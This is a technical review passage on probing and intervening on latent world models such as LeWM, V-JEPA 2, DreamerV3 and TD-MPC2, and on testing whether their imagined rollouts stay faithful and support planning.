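Four directions were enough for velocity edits to pass, and the procedure succeeded in at least two of three newly trained models, as the replication rule required. Position edits failed the specificity controls. Of these tests, the velocity edit is the closest to what planning requires, because the model's own dynamics must produce a correct future from the edited state. But the setting was favourable, because the model received numerical observations instead of images and its training included trajectories with this kind of velocity change. The directions also come from differences between latents, so the result doesn't show that a probe's weight vector would work as well.

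*I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) also edits the latent state and then runs the learned dynamics, in this case on the two-joint arm Reacher. The model had learned a dependence of the outer joint on the inner one, and changing the latent entry for the inner joint produced visual changes consistent with that dependence.

An edit meant to change one variable can also change another. *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, a blog post by orikabeli, describes an informal experiment on LeWM that tried to move the arm (the round agent) and the block separately on PushT. Steering along a ridge probe's weights moved the arm smoothly and controllably, but every edit meant to move the block sideways moved the arm nearly as much as the block. The post attributes this to the training data, in which the block moves only when the arm pushes it.

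That explanation is plausible but untested. Small networks could predict the positions of both objects from the latent with an R² of at least 0.984, so the two objects are distinguishable in the latent for ordinary frames. The post proposes testing the explanation by retraining on frames with independently placed objects. The experiment used only ten frames and left out the dynamics model, so its results apply to the encoder's latents and not to LeWM's imagined futures. In the same experiment, a linear probe could read the block's horizontal position from the first encoder layer with an R² of 0.73, but specific edits became possible only around the tenth layer.

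### Several kinds of intervention on V-JEPA 2

*Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents* (2026) combines three families of interventions with four matched controls, using 400 synthetic clips with eight directions of motion. Probes on the frozen encoder identified the direction with 96% accuracy at layer 4 and 100% by layer 7. Removing the subspace for direction at layer 7 had 43 times the effect of the random-direction controls, and 54 times in a larger version of the model.

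Some findings are less favourable to the idea of a neat state variable. The subspace takes up about 584 of the latent's 1,024 dimensions (57%), so direction is spread widely. Removing one random direction in the latent space would naturally do far less than removing a subspace that large, so the comparison depends heavily on how well the controls match the subspace. On real video, the ratio falls from 43 to 5.3. The study's measure of alignment between subspaces is only 0.35, although the retained causal effect is 0.99. The study's interpretation is that the function is stable while the geometry changes.

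Because of the controls, this is better evidence that the direction subspace is special than Zhang's correlations are. But the interventions are on the encoder, so they do not establish that V-JEPA 2's predictor uses the same subspace to predict what happens next.

### Removal tests

Steering shows that a model responds when someone changes a direction. It doesn't show that the model depends on that direction in normal operation. Removal tests address this second question by erasing the quantity and measuring how much the model's performance suffers. The simplest version replaces each latent's coordinate along ŵ with the average one:

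z′ = z − (ŵ·(z − μ))ŵ

where μ is the mean latent. The original probe now gives the same answer for every input. Another probe may still find the quantity elsewhere, so researchers can repeat the fitting and erasing, as Joseph and colleagues did. Elazar and colleagues call the general approach amnesic probing. For LeWM, one could erase the block's position from the encoded state, run the dynamics model, and see whether predictions of the block get worse.

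Random controls are harder to choose here than in steering, because some directions hold much more of the latents' variation than others. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) erased a 24-dimensional subspace for speed from the video features that a language model receives, and accuracy on new combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. A random 24-dimensional subspace contains about a seventh as much energy (squared length), so the paper also erased a random subspace with matching energy. That left accuracy at 97.2%. Erasing the speed subspace changed scores on questions about the videos' content by at most 1.5 points, so the damage was fairly specific to motion.

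Steering along a direction can change a model's behavior even when removing that direction has little effect. *Same Outcome, Different Readout* (2026) tested both on a language model that chooses actions after good or bad announcements. Steering along a "valence" direction changed 3.8% of actions, while none of eight random directions of the same length changed more than 1%. But erasing the valence direction only reduced the difference between the model's responses to good and bad announcements from 0.313 to 0.303, so the model relied mostly on something else.

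Neither outcome of a removal test is conclusive alone. If performance drops, the edit may have also erased a correlated quantity, such as the agent's position along with the block's. If performance doesn't drop, the model may have used another copy of the erased information. In V-JEPA 2, for example, the direction of motion can be read along dozens of axes, so erasing one of them would be a weak test of whether the model needs the direction of motion.

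### Edits that work through an unused pathway

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raise a subtler objection in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023). An edit can produce exactly the right output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their example is a network with three hidden units, which one can write as

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  y = 2h₂ + h₃

Only h₃ carries the input x to the output y. The unit h₁ varies with x but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output if it changed but is the same for every input. If we run the network on another input, x′, and copy the component of its hidden state along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 into the first run, we add (x′ − x)/2 to both h₁ and h₂. Because h₂ has weight 2 in the output, y changes by x′ − x, the same change that copying h₃ would produce. The edit therefore changes the output as intended even though the network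 doesn't use v to compute y.

Makelov and colleagues propose two checks. The first is to drop the part of v that cannot affect the output, here h₁, and repeat the edit. If the effect stays about the same, that is evidence against an illusion. In the example, the effect vanishes because h₂ is the same in both runs. The second is to compare how much real inputs vary along the two parts of v.

A ridge probe partly avoids this problem. Its weights are a combination of the centred latents, so it gives no weight to a unit that never varies. In the example, a probe for x would use h₁ and h₃ equally, and steering along it would change the output only through h₃. The protection is weaker in a real latent because even a nearly dormant direction contains some noise, which a weakly penalised probe can fit.

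*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) shows that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, so checks based on it can reject good explanations. It also argues that the illusions seen in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their edits.

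Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a way to detect suspicious edits without settling that dispute. They compare copying part of a state with copying all of it. If Δ is the difference between the two states, g is the gradient of the output, and P projects onto the chosen part, then to first order

g·Δ = g·PΔ + g·(I − P)Δ

Copying part of the state can therefore have a larger effect than copying all of it only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the three-unit example, the component along v adds x′ − x to the output, the component along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts the same amount, and h₃ adds it again. The first two effects cancel, so copying the whole state adds x′ − x.

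In language models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that directions trained to have a large effect often had a larger effect than the whole state. In one small model, such a direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective to target the network's natural effect. Training a linear probe doesn't reward large effects, because it ignores effects on the output. But a researcher can reintroduce the bias by trying many layers and shift sizes and reporting the most dramatic result.

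For the same comparison in a world model, one can replace the whole latent with the encoding of a frame that differs only in the block's position, run the dynamics model, and record how far the predicted block moves. If a shift along the probe's direction, scaled to the same change in position, moves the predicted block much further, there is reason to suspect that the shift does something the encoder's own latents do not.

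## Applying the probe to imagined states

Suppose a puck slides without friction, moving one unit per step. A world model encodes it perfectly, so the latent contains its exact position p and velocity v. The dynamics model adds the velocity to the position correctly, but it also shrinks the velocity by 5% at each step:

p̂ₜ₊₁ = p̂ₜ + v̂ₜ,  v̂ₜ₊₁ = 0.95 v̂ₜ

A linear probe for position has an R² of 1 on encoded states. Even the first imagined position is exact, because it uses the velocity that the encoder supplied. After n steps, however, the imagined puck has moved only

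1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ = 20(1 − 0.95ⁿ)

units, and it never gets past 20 however long the rollout lasts.

| Steps | True distance | Imagined distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.52 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.03 |
| 30 | 30 | 15.71 |

No probe on encoded states can detect this error, because the encoder makes no error. Applying the same probe to the imagined states would reveal the error, since the probe would return 15.7 at step 30, where the correct value is 30.

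Real dynamics models can shrink their latents in a similar way, and *LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) explains why training may not correct this. Its models train on eight-step clips. If each step shrinks the volume of a small cloud of latents by 1%, about 92% of the volume remains after eight steps, which barely affects the loss, but only about 60% remains after 50. Regularisers such as SIGReg don't prevent this because they act on the encoder's output. With the encoder held fixed, two ordinary dynamics models (a small feedforward network and a transformer) contracted their rollouts in all five test environments. A third model, which preserves volume by design, predicted positions most accurately at long horizons in four of the five environments. But LeWM, which has a richer encoder that uses three frames, was more accurate than the volume-preserving model in four of the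 five, so shrinkage is only one source of error.

### Freezing the probe

To test imagined states, researchers keep the probe they fitted on encoded states and change only its input.

1. They fit the probe on encoded states from the training episodes and freeze its weights.
2. They encode the start of a test episode and roll the dynamics model forward under the recorded actions.
3. They apply the probe to each imagined state ẑₜ₊ₖ and compare the result with the simulator's true state at time t + k.
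4. For reference, they apply the same probe to zₜ₊ₖ, the encoding of the frame that really followed.

The recorded actions matter because the true future is known only for actions that someone carried out. If a policy chooses new actions inside the model, researchers have to replay those actions in the simulator to find out what would have happened.

*LiND-JEPA* applies a frozen ridge probe to rollouts from four world models, including LeWM and DINO-WM. For all four, the correlation between the probe's readings and the true coordinates falls as the rollout gets longer. The puck's error might not lower the correlation, though. If many pucks start at the same place with different velocities, each imagined puck has travelled 52% of the true distance after 30 steps, so the correlation is still 1. R² would be 0.77 if the velocities average zero.

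The reference reading in the last step shows how much of the error was present before the dynamics model predicted anything. *ALPS* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared six image encoders by training the same kind of dynamics model on each, then using a probe trained on real frames to read the state from predictions five steps ahead. On PushT, the error in the block's position ranged from 5.64 to 11.96 units. On a navigation task called Wall, all six encoders had errors between 9.69 and 9.91. The probe's error on real frames was already close to this range, so the Wall test could hardly distinguish the encoders.

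### Separating the probe's error from the model's

Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, make the comparison explicit by defining three errors for a prediction one step ahead. If D is the frozen probe, s the true state and d a measure of squared error, they are

encoding error = d(D(zₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)

prediction error = d(D(ẑₜ₊₁), sₜ₊₁)

excess error = prediction error − encoding error

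Cheung and He divide the squared error of each state variable by that variable's variance in the training data and average the results, so an error of 0.01 roughly corresponds to an R² of 0.99. Their probe is a two-layer neural network, but the definitions also apply to a linear probe. If the dynamics model is perfect, ẑₜ₊₁ equals zₜ₊₁, so the excess error is zero however bad the probe is.

They measured these errors for released LeWM checkpoints on three tasks. OGBench-Cube is the one in which a robot arm moves a cube.

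| Task | Encoding error | Prediction error | Share due to excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.00260 | 0.00334 | 22% |
| TwoRoom | 0.00003 | 0.01017 | over 99% |
| OGBench-Cube | 0.24421 | 0.24492 | 0.3% |

In TwoRoom, the probe decodes the state from real frames almost perfectly, so nearly all of the prediction error comes from the dynamics model. In Cube, the probe fails to explain about a quarter of the state's variance, even on real frames. The excess error is tiny, but that is weak evidence of good predictions, because the probe cannot detect errors in quantities it cannot decode. The cube's yaw may be one of them, since Maes and colleagues found that even nonlinear probes barely recover it.

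Cheung and He conclude that the Cube model predicts worse than extrapolating the current velocity. This comparison seems biased against the dynamics model, because almost all of the model's measured error comes from the probe, while the extrapolation was calculated from the true state and includes no probe error. In another test, they gave the model an action from a different transition, and prediction error rose 2.1-fold on Cube, 15.7-fold on TwoRoom and 29.1-fold on PushT. The Cube model therefore responds to actions, and its probe can detect a badly wrong prediction, though perhaps not a slightly wrong one.

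### Lower prediction error without better planning

Cheung and He then asked whether reducing the prediction error improves planning. They continued training the released LeWM checkpoints for five epochs, with three training seeds per task, and saved the PushT models after every epoch. They tested planning on 50 goals with three planning seeds. The table shows averages for PushT. Latent drift is the distance ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖, which does not involve the probe. The last column covers only episodes in which the block starts in a position that is rare in the training data.

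| Epoch | Prediction error | Latent drift | Planning success | Success from rare positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00334 | 1.123 | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 0.00227 | 0.839 | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 0.00211 | 0.814 | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | 0.00207 | 0.787 | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | 0.00203 | 0.774 | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | 0.00201 | 0.768 | 94.7% | 87.5% |

In the first epoch, prediction error fell by 32% and planning success rose by 4.4 percentage points. Over the next four epochs, prediction error kept falling in every training run, but planning stopped improving. Across the 15 checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, planning success had a correlation of −0.010 with prediction error and −0.175 with latent drift. Including the original checkpoint changes the correlation with prediction error to −0.88, but that depends entirely on the improvement in the first epoch.

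The rare starting positions make it less likely that planning had reached its ceiling, because success there began at 80% and still stopped rising after the first epoch.

A bigger problem is that, in absolute terms, the later epochs reduced the prediction error by only about a quarter as much as the first epoch did. If planning had kept improving at the same rate per unit of error, it would have gained only about one more percentage point. Cheung and He estimate that a single evaluation cannot resolve differences below 4 to 7 points, so the study could not have detected that gain. With 15 checkpoints, a correlation near zero is also compatible with true values between about −0.5 and 0.5, even if one treats the checkpoints as independent. The PushT result shows that planning gains after the first epoch were small, but it does not show that prediction error and planning were no longer related.

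The TwoRoom result is stronger evidence. Five more epochs cut the prediction error by 93%, while planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to 3.1). The original model reached 82% to 88% of its goals, depending on the planning seed, so there was room to improve. However, the error was small to begin with. A prediction error of 0.010 corresponds to a typical position error of about a tenth of the positions' standard deviation, and errors that small may not have been what limited planning.

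Planning gains did not correspond to reductions in prediction error across tasks either. On PushT, a 40% reduction came with a gain of 4.9 points (interval 1.1 to 8.9), the only gain the study could clearly distinguish from zero. Percentage reductions are hard to compare across tasks, though, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in how much of the error comes from the probe.

Within a single model, prediction and planning did get worse in the same places. The original PushT model predicted the block's position less accurately where training data were sparse, and its planning success was 18 points lower there than where data were plentiful (interval 2 to 39). Sparse data could cause both problems, but those positions are also closer to the edges of the workspace, where the task may be harder. Cheung and He trained with 44% of examples from sparse regions instead of 27%, but detected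 no change in the block-position error or planning success in those regions.

The most useful part of the study may be a control run. Cheung and He had originally wanted to test an added training loss that makes the encoder's latents predict the physical state. In TwoRoom, five more epochs of training reduced prediction error by 92% with the added loss and 93% without it. On PushT, the reductions were 42% with the loss and 40% without it. Planning success did not differ clearly on any task. Without the control, the added loss would have appeared to cause the 92% reduction in TwoRoom.

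The unchanged models' success rates varied across planning seeds, from 84% to 96% on PushT and from 58% to 84% on Cube. A single-seed comparison could therefore show a difference of ten points or more between two equally good models.

### A driving model that seems to forget obstacles

Cheung and He looked only one step ahead, where the puck's position would still be exact. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, applied a probe to 15 imagined steps in CARLA, a driving simulator. They trained one world model with Dreamer's recurrent architecture on 96,000 frames of expert driving. The probe is a small neural network that predicts whether an obstacle is ahead. They trained it together with the world model, so the probe's loss also pushed the encoder to represent obstacles.

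They tested the probe on 100 sequences with an obstacle and 100 without. They encoded each sequence up to the frame where the car encounters the obstacle, let the dynamics model continue under the agent's planned actions, and applied the frozen probe at each step. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random sequence with an obstacle higher than a random sequence without one, so 0.5 is chance. Separation is the difference between the two groups' average scores.

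| State | AUC | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 0.851 | 4.89 |
| Imagined, 1 step | 0.788 | 3.59 |
| Imagined, 5 steps | 0.768 | 3.01 |
| Imagined, 10 steps | 0.742 | 2.54 |
| Imagined, 15 steps | 0.707 | 2.11 |

Kwon and colleagues write in the abstract that this decay isolates the dynamics model as the bottleneck because the probe is the same throughout. In the body of the paper, they acknowledge that a probe trained on encoded states may work less well on imagined ones, but they argue that a fixed offset between the two kinds of state would lower the scores only at the first step, whereas the scores keep falling.

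This argument has some force, but it doesn't rule out a problem with the probe. Nearly half of the drop in separation, 1.30 out of 2.78, occurs at the first step, where a fixed offset would take effect. The later decline could also come partly from the probe, because imagined states can move further from its training data as the rollout gets longer.

The decay in the score is also hard to interpret because the labels indicate only whether there was an obstacle at the start of the rollout. If the car passes the obstacle or turns away from it within 15 steps, an accurate imagined state should contain less evidence of an obstacle, and the score should fall. Applying the probe to encodings of the real frames at those later steps would have settled this, but Kwon and colleagues report the encoded score only for the starting frame. In Cheung and He's terms, the study has a prediction error for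 every step but an encoding error only for step 0. A dynamics model that loses information about obstacles would produce this decay, but without encoded scores for the later steps, the decay can't be attributed to the dynamics model alone.

The planner also had an uncertainty signal, the disagreement between five networks that each predict the next latent. This signal distinguished rollouts with an obstacle from those without at close to chance, with an AUC of 0.52 after one step and 0.51 after 15. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the planner has no warning that it has lost the obstacle. Their test is indirect, because disagreement is supposed to indicate unreliable predictions, and in a good model the networks could agree equally closely with and without an obstacle. A more direct test would check whether disagreement increases with the error in the imagined state.

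The car avoided all 28 obstacles when the planner received their true coordinates and none without them. This difference is weak evidence about the dynamics model, because removing the coordinates switched off six mechanisms at once, including the penalty for staying in an obstacle's path. Kwon and colleagues also tried a planning cost that favours latents typical of clear roads. This cost distinguished the encoded states correctly, but the car still avoided no obstacles. An AUC of 0.71 means that some information remained after all 15 steps, so the planner may also have used it poorly.

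### When the probe is outside its training range

The doubt about the CARLA probe applies to any frozen probe. A regression is reliable only on inputs like those used to fit it, and a dynamics model can produce latents that the encoder would never output. A falling score can therefore mean that the imagined future is wrong, that the probe decodes it inaccurately, or both.

For a linear probe with weights w, the effect is easy to write down. Its readings of the imagined and the encoded state differ by

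w·ẑ − w·z = w·(ẑ − z)

so the probe registers drift only along w. Because a weakly penalised probe can put large weights on directions in which its training latents barely varied, a small, physically meaningless drift in such a direction can change the reading a lot. The penalty that works best on encoded states may therefore be too weak for imagined ones. A nonlinear probe can behave even less predictably outside its training range, because nothing constrains the function it learned there.

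Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, tested in TwoRoom how well a network trained on encoded states works on imagined ones. Singh trained a small neural network on pairs of encoded states to estimate how many frames apart they were, then replaced the first state in each pair with an imagined one. With Singh's own LeWM checkpoint, the average error rose only from 12.47 to 12.86 frames. With the checkpoint released by Maes and colleagues, which predicts less accurately, it rose by 74%, from 10.37 to 18.04. After Singh trained the network on both kinds of pair, its errors with the released checkpoint were 7.37 frames on encoded states and 8.21 on imagined ones. Most of the 74% increase was therefore due to the network, since the imagined states still contained the information it needed.

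Refitting a probe on imagined states can hide real errors. In the puck example, the imagined position after 30 steps is wrong, yet a linear probe can recover the true one exactly as p̂ + 66.6v̂. A probe fitted on imagined states from step 30 would learn these weights and score an R² of 1. A good score from a refitted probe therefore shows that the information has survived, but only the frozen probe shows whether the imagined state represents the right position in the same way as an encoded state does. A planner such as LeWM's needs this because it compares imagined states directly with an encoded goal. If the frozen probe does badly and the refitted one does well, the information is present in a changed form.

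Another check compares the latents directly, without the probe. Latent rollout consistency does this over many steps, and Cheung and He's latent drift does it for one step. Across their 15 PushT checkpoints, average drift and average excess error had a correlation of 0.85, which they take as evidence that the probe's readings are meaningful. But the two would also correlate if the probe were merely failing on unfamiliar latents, since larger drift takes the latents further from the probe's training data. For individual PushT predictions the correlation was only 0.012, so large drift did not identify the predictions with large physical errors. The drift measurements do show that the mismatch between prediction and planning does not depend on the probe, because drift fell by 77% in TwoRoom with no gain in planning.

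A third option is to compare the probe's reading of the imagined state with its reading of the corresponding encoded state, instead of with the true state. This removes any bias that the two readings share. *Nothing to Disagree About* (Khan and Šiljak, 2026) used both comparisons on DINO-WM in PushT. When the floor was made slippery, so the block kept sliding after a push, the one-step error in the block's position rose 2.79-fold measured against the true position and 3.04-fold measured against the probe's reading of the encoded real frame. The probe's bias therefore did not cause the increase.

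Their study also shows why researchers need the reference reading at every step. In images 512 pixels wide, the probe's error on real frames, with no imagined states involved, was 2.3 pixels for recorded episodes but 16.6 pixels by step 50 of new episodes run in the simulator. The new episodes probably moved the block to places that were rare in the probe's training data. Without the reference, researchers could easily mistake that increase for a failure of the dynamics model.

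In *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) addressed the problem by changing the training. Their model encodes a snapshot of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard example of chaotic motion, then predicts latents and decodes them into later snapshots. During training, the decoder usually receives only encoded states and predictions one step ahead, so they added a loss on states decoded from long rollouts. With the same number of parameters, forecasts stayed below a fixed error threshold for 6.97 time units instead of 3.87.

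They also measured how far the imagined states drifted from the encoded ones, on a scale where 1 is the average distance between two unrelated encoded states. After 3.9 time units, the distance was 0.39 with the usual training and 0.33 with the new loss, and both later approached 1. When both models had drifted 0.3, the decoding error was 0.38 with the usual training and 0.28 with the new loss. At 0.4, the errors were 0.52 and 0.47.

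These numbers suggest that a probe trained only near real observations adds noticeable error of its own on drifted latents. They do not show how much, because the new loss also changed the encoder and the dynamics model, so the same distance may correspond to different physical errors in the two models. One could isolate the probe's effect by freezing a single world model and training two probes on it, one on encoded states alone and the other on both encoded states and rollouts. The results also come from a single physical system with no actions, and the paper's control experiments were preliminary. With less data, the new loss gave large gains in those experiments when the models also trained for fewer steps, but most of the gains disappeared when both models trained for the full number of steps.

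### Rollouts that look normal and are wrong

Imagined states can also be wrong while staying well within the range of the probe's training data. The puck is an example if that data includes slow pucks, because each imagined state is then an ordinary encoding of a puck that has slowed down. A test for unusual latents would not flag these states, and the probe would correctly decode the puck's imagined position.

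Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026), in *Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic*, found something similar with DreamerV3 and a simulated two-legged walker. They varied the floor's friction from 0.1 to 1.7 times its normal value. On the slipperiest floor, the walking policy's reward fell to about 200, from roughly 650 at half the normal friction. At each friction level, they gave the world model five real observations and let it imagine the rest of a 64-step sequence. They then measured how much the torso's vertical motion departed from constant velocity:

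K = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ₊₁ − kin(x̂ₜ)‖²

Here x̂ contains the torso's height and vertical velocity, T is the number of steps, and kin extrapolates one step at constant velocity. In the simulator, a tenfold drop in friction multiplied K by about 1.7. In the imagined rollouts, K did not change detectably with friction for any of three separately trained models, and a repeat with the walker's joint angles gave the same pattern. Adding noise to the observed joint angles did change K, so the measure can respond. The imagined gait apparently stayed much the same on floors where the simulated walker slipped.

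The original models were trained only on normal friction, so they could not have learned what slipping looks like. As a control, Schäfer and colleagues trained another model with friction that varied between episodes. Its imagined gait did not respond to friction either. But the policy trained with it had learned to handle slippery floors, which roughly halved the effect of friction in the simulator, and the difference between simulator and model was no longer statistically clear. Five observations also cover only an eighth of a second, less than one stride, so even an excellent model might not have been able to infer how slippery the floor was. Giving the model longer sequences of observations would show whether it can use evidence of friction when the observations contain it.

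The paper's broader claim that world models extrapolate motion regardless of forces goes beyond this evidence. Over 64 steps, the imagined torso departed from constant velocity about 30 times as much as the real one, which is hard to reconcile with simple extrapolation. Schäfer and colleagues treat the lack of response to friction, rather than the size of K, as the key evidence. That lack of response supports the narrower conclusion that these rollouts do not reflect the floor's friction.

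Khan and Šiljak's slippery-floor test shows the cause more clearly. DINO-WM's dynamics model receives three past frames, which should be enough to show the block sliding, and a probe recovers the block's position from the encoded states to within 2.7 pixels. When Khan and Šiljak removed all visible motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, the released model's error on the slippery floor fell slightly, by less than 3%. Swapping in earlier frames from a different scene raised the error by 6% to 65% across the models they tested. The dynamics model therefore uses the content of past frames but ignores how the block moved between them, even though the encoded states contain that information. The likely reason is that in the training data the block moves only while the agent is pushing it, so the current frame and the action are usually enough to predict the next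 frame.

Imagined rollouts may drift toward familiar states. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained five world models with Dreamer's architecture on each of four simulated control tasks. They let each model imagine 50 steps with its own policy, read the body's position from the imagined states with a decoder, and replayed the same actions in the simulator. The position error grew during the rollouts, but disagreement between five networks predicting the next latent did not. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar starting states, while in rollouts from unfamiliar ones it started high and quickly fell to the same level. The models also systematically predicted higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions.

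Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor, meaning that the dynamics model pulls rollouts toward parts of the latent space that were common in training. Since a trained agent mostly experiences successful behaviour, those regions tend to have high predicted rewards. The growing error and the inflated rewards are well supported, but the evidence for the attractor is weaker. It consists of two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, which they describe as observations and not definitive findings. They also chose the unfamiliar starting states because disagreement was high there, and extreme values tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, so some of the fall in disagreement would have occurred without any attractor. This objection does not apply to the low disagreement in rollouts from familiar states.

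Khan and Šiljak did not find an attractor in DINO-WM, where disagreement between three dynamics models kept rising over 50 imagined steps. But disagreement became a poor predictor of the physical error, as the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.56 one step ahead to 0.22 after 15 steps. On the slippery floor, disagreement fell by 23% even though the one-step error nearly tripled.

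## Comparing imagined and encoded states in DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider directly compared imagined states with encoded ones in three families of world models, and used probes to look for the cause when the states differed. Before testing any trained model, they defined how an accurate model would behave and tested their measures on a simulator with known faults.

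### A definition of a faithful model

Let T(s, a) be the physical state that follows state s under action a, and let r(s) be the latent that the encoder computes when the environment is in state s. (If one image does not show the whole state, the encoder needs several.) A model with dynamics f is faithful if

f(r(s), a) = r(T(s, a)) for every state s and action a

and if r gives different latents to different states. In other words, predicting the result of an action in latent space must give the same latent as carrying out the action and encoding what happens. If this holds for one step, it holds for whole rollouts, because each imagined state is then also an encoded state and the equation applies to it again. The second condition rules out a collapsed encoder, which satisfies the equation trivially.

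The definition does not require the latent to encode positions or velocities linearly, so a faithful model can have a low linear probe score. The sliding puck model is the opposite case. Its encoded states had a perfect linear probe score, but its dynamics model was wrong.

### Latent rollout consistency

Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how nearly a model satisfies the equation. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start one rollout at the beginning of each test episode, replay the recorded actions and compare the imagined state after H steps with the encoded one:

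LRC(H) = 1 − Σₑ ‖zₑ − ẑₑ‖² / Σₑ ‖zₑ − z̄‖²

Here zₑ is the encoded state H steps into episode e, ẑₑ is the imagined state, and z̄ is the mean encoded state at that step. The formula averages the R² of each latent entry, weighted by the entry's variance, so errors in entries that barely vary hardly count. DreamerV3 samples its imagined states at random, so 500 rollouts from the same start are averaged for that model.

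Scaling down the latents lowers the raw prediction error but does not improve LRC, because LRC's numerator and denominator shrink together. LRC can still improve when the latents lose information. In Reacher, an arm has to bring its fingertip to a target that stays still during an episode. An encoder that recorded only the target's position could have an LRC of 1 at every horizon, but the model would be useless for moving the arm.

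Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026), in *world2vec*, acknowledge that collapsed latents can get a high LRC, so they add a retrieval test. The imagined state is used to pick out the correct encoded future from a set that also contains 512 wrong ones, so guessing succeeds about 0.2% of the time. One of their CartPole models had an LRC of 0.89 after one second, but it retrieved the correct future only 37% of the time, and a probe for the physical state had an R² of 0.39. The dynamics model predicted the latents well, but the latents left out much of the state or stored it in a form the probe could not read.

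### A perfect simulator, corrupted in three ways

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested how known faults affect probe scores, LRC and reward by building a CartPole planner with no learned parts. At each decision, the planner draws 50 random sequences of ten actions, runs each through a copy of the true simulator, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. They then corrupted one part at a time with noise of up to half each variable's typical scale.

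The simplest version showed why probes on encoded states miss faulty dynamics. When only the transitions are noisy, the probes' R² stays at 1 while reward and LRC fall.

Another version passes the state through a fixed, invertible nonlinear function, and the planner works in the new coordinates. Linear probes score poorly even without noise, although the planner has the same information and an exact simulator, so the low score does not indicate an error in the model. Adding noise to the transitions lowers reward as before.

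The last version keeps the simulator exact and adds noise to the encoder. Probe scores and reward can both stay high while LRC falls sharply. If the noise has a standard deviation of ε times that of the variable, a linear probe should still reach an R² of about 1/(1 + ε²), which is 0.99 for ε = 0.1 and 0.8 for ε = 0.5. Reward can stay high because the planner gets a new estimate of the state at every decision, so each error affects only one choice. LRC falls because a 30-step rollout carries forward the error in its first state, and a swinging pole can amplify that error.

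This last result counts against LRC as much as against probes. An agent that replans often can do well with a model whose long rollouts are poor. The noise in all three versions was also random, whereas a trained model's errors tend to be systematic. A planner can then select the actions whose value the model overestimates.

### Trained models on three tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), CartPole and Reacher. They trained separate models on the simulator's true state and on pixels, with four random seeds for each combination, which makes 72 models. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned by acting in the environment for up to a million steps. LeWorldModel learned from 2,000 recorded episodes, half from a random policy and half from a trained TD-MPC2 agent.

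LeWM has no policy or reward head, so a planner chose its actions. Planning with LeWM's usual cost, the latent distance to the goal, earned less reward than planning with a cost based on a probe. The probe decodes each imagined state into physical variables, and the cost is the distance to the goal in those variables. All of LeWM's rewards come from planning with the probe-based cost, so they are more favourable to LeWM than rewards from its usual cost would be.

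With nonlinear probes, position and angle errors were mostly 0% to 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, and differed little between models trained on states and models trained on pixels. Velocity errors ranged from 3% to 22% of the control's, and were much lower for models trained on states. On CartPole, the median velocity error was roughly 2 to 15 times larger for models trained on pixels, depending on the model and the variable. The errors were largest at high speeds, where a mistake in velocity moves the predicted position furthest.

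Rollouts from pixels also deteriorated faster, and their LRC approached that of a baseline that predicts no change. The agents still earned rewards. On CartPole, TD-MPC2 trained on pixels had an LRC of only 0.30 after ten steps, but the same kind of model earned 894 out of a possible 1,000 in tests by Schmidt and colleagues.

The pattern also appears in a much larger model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested a released version of TD-MPC2 with 317 million parameters, trained on the true states of 30 control tasks. Across the tasks, reward had a rank correlation of −0.11 (p = 0.56) with LRC after 30 steps. On most of the walking tasks, the model earned nearly maximal reward even though its LRC was close to zero. LRC tended to be lower on tasks with more state variables (rank correlation −0.53). Because this model was not trained on images, learning from pixels cannot be the only cause of poor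 rollouts.

A horizon of 30 steps may be longer than these agents need. TD-MPC2 predicts only three steps ahead when it chooses an action and uses its value head to estimate later rewards, while DreamerV3's policy chooses actions without predicting future states. A low LRC at 30 steps shows that such an agent does not succeed by accurately simulating all 30 steps, but its predictions may still be accurate over the horizon it uses.

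### TD-MPC2 without its task-trained heads

If TD-MPC2's value head makes up for inaccurate rollouts, the agent should do worse without it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested this by freezing the encoder and the dynamics model and planning without the reward, value and policy heads. A small neural network, trained as a probe on episodes from a random policy, decoded every imagined state. The planner minimized the weighted squared distance between the decoded state and the goal, summed over the plan. For Pendulum and CartPole, they varied how far ahead the planner looked and had it try 300 action sequences in each of 30 rounds of the cross-entropy method.

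| Task | Input | Approximate reward with dynamics alone | Steps of lookahead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | true state | 900 | 20 to 50 |
| Pendulum | pixels | 550 | 20 to 50 |
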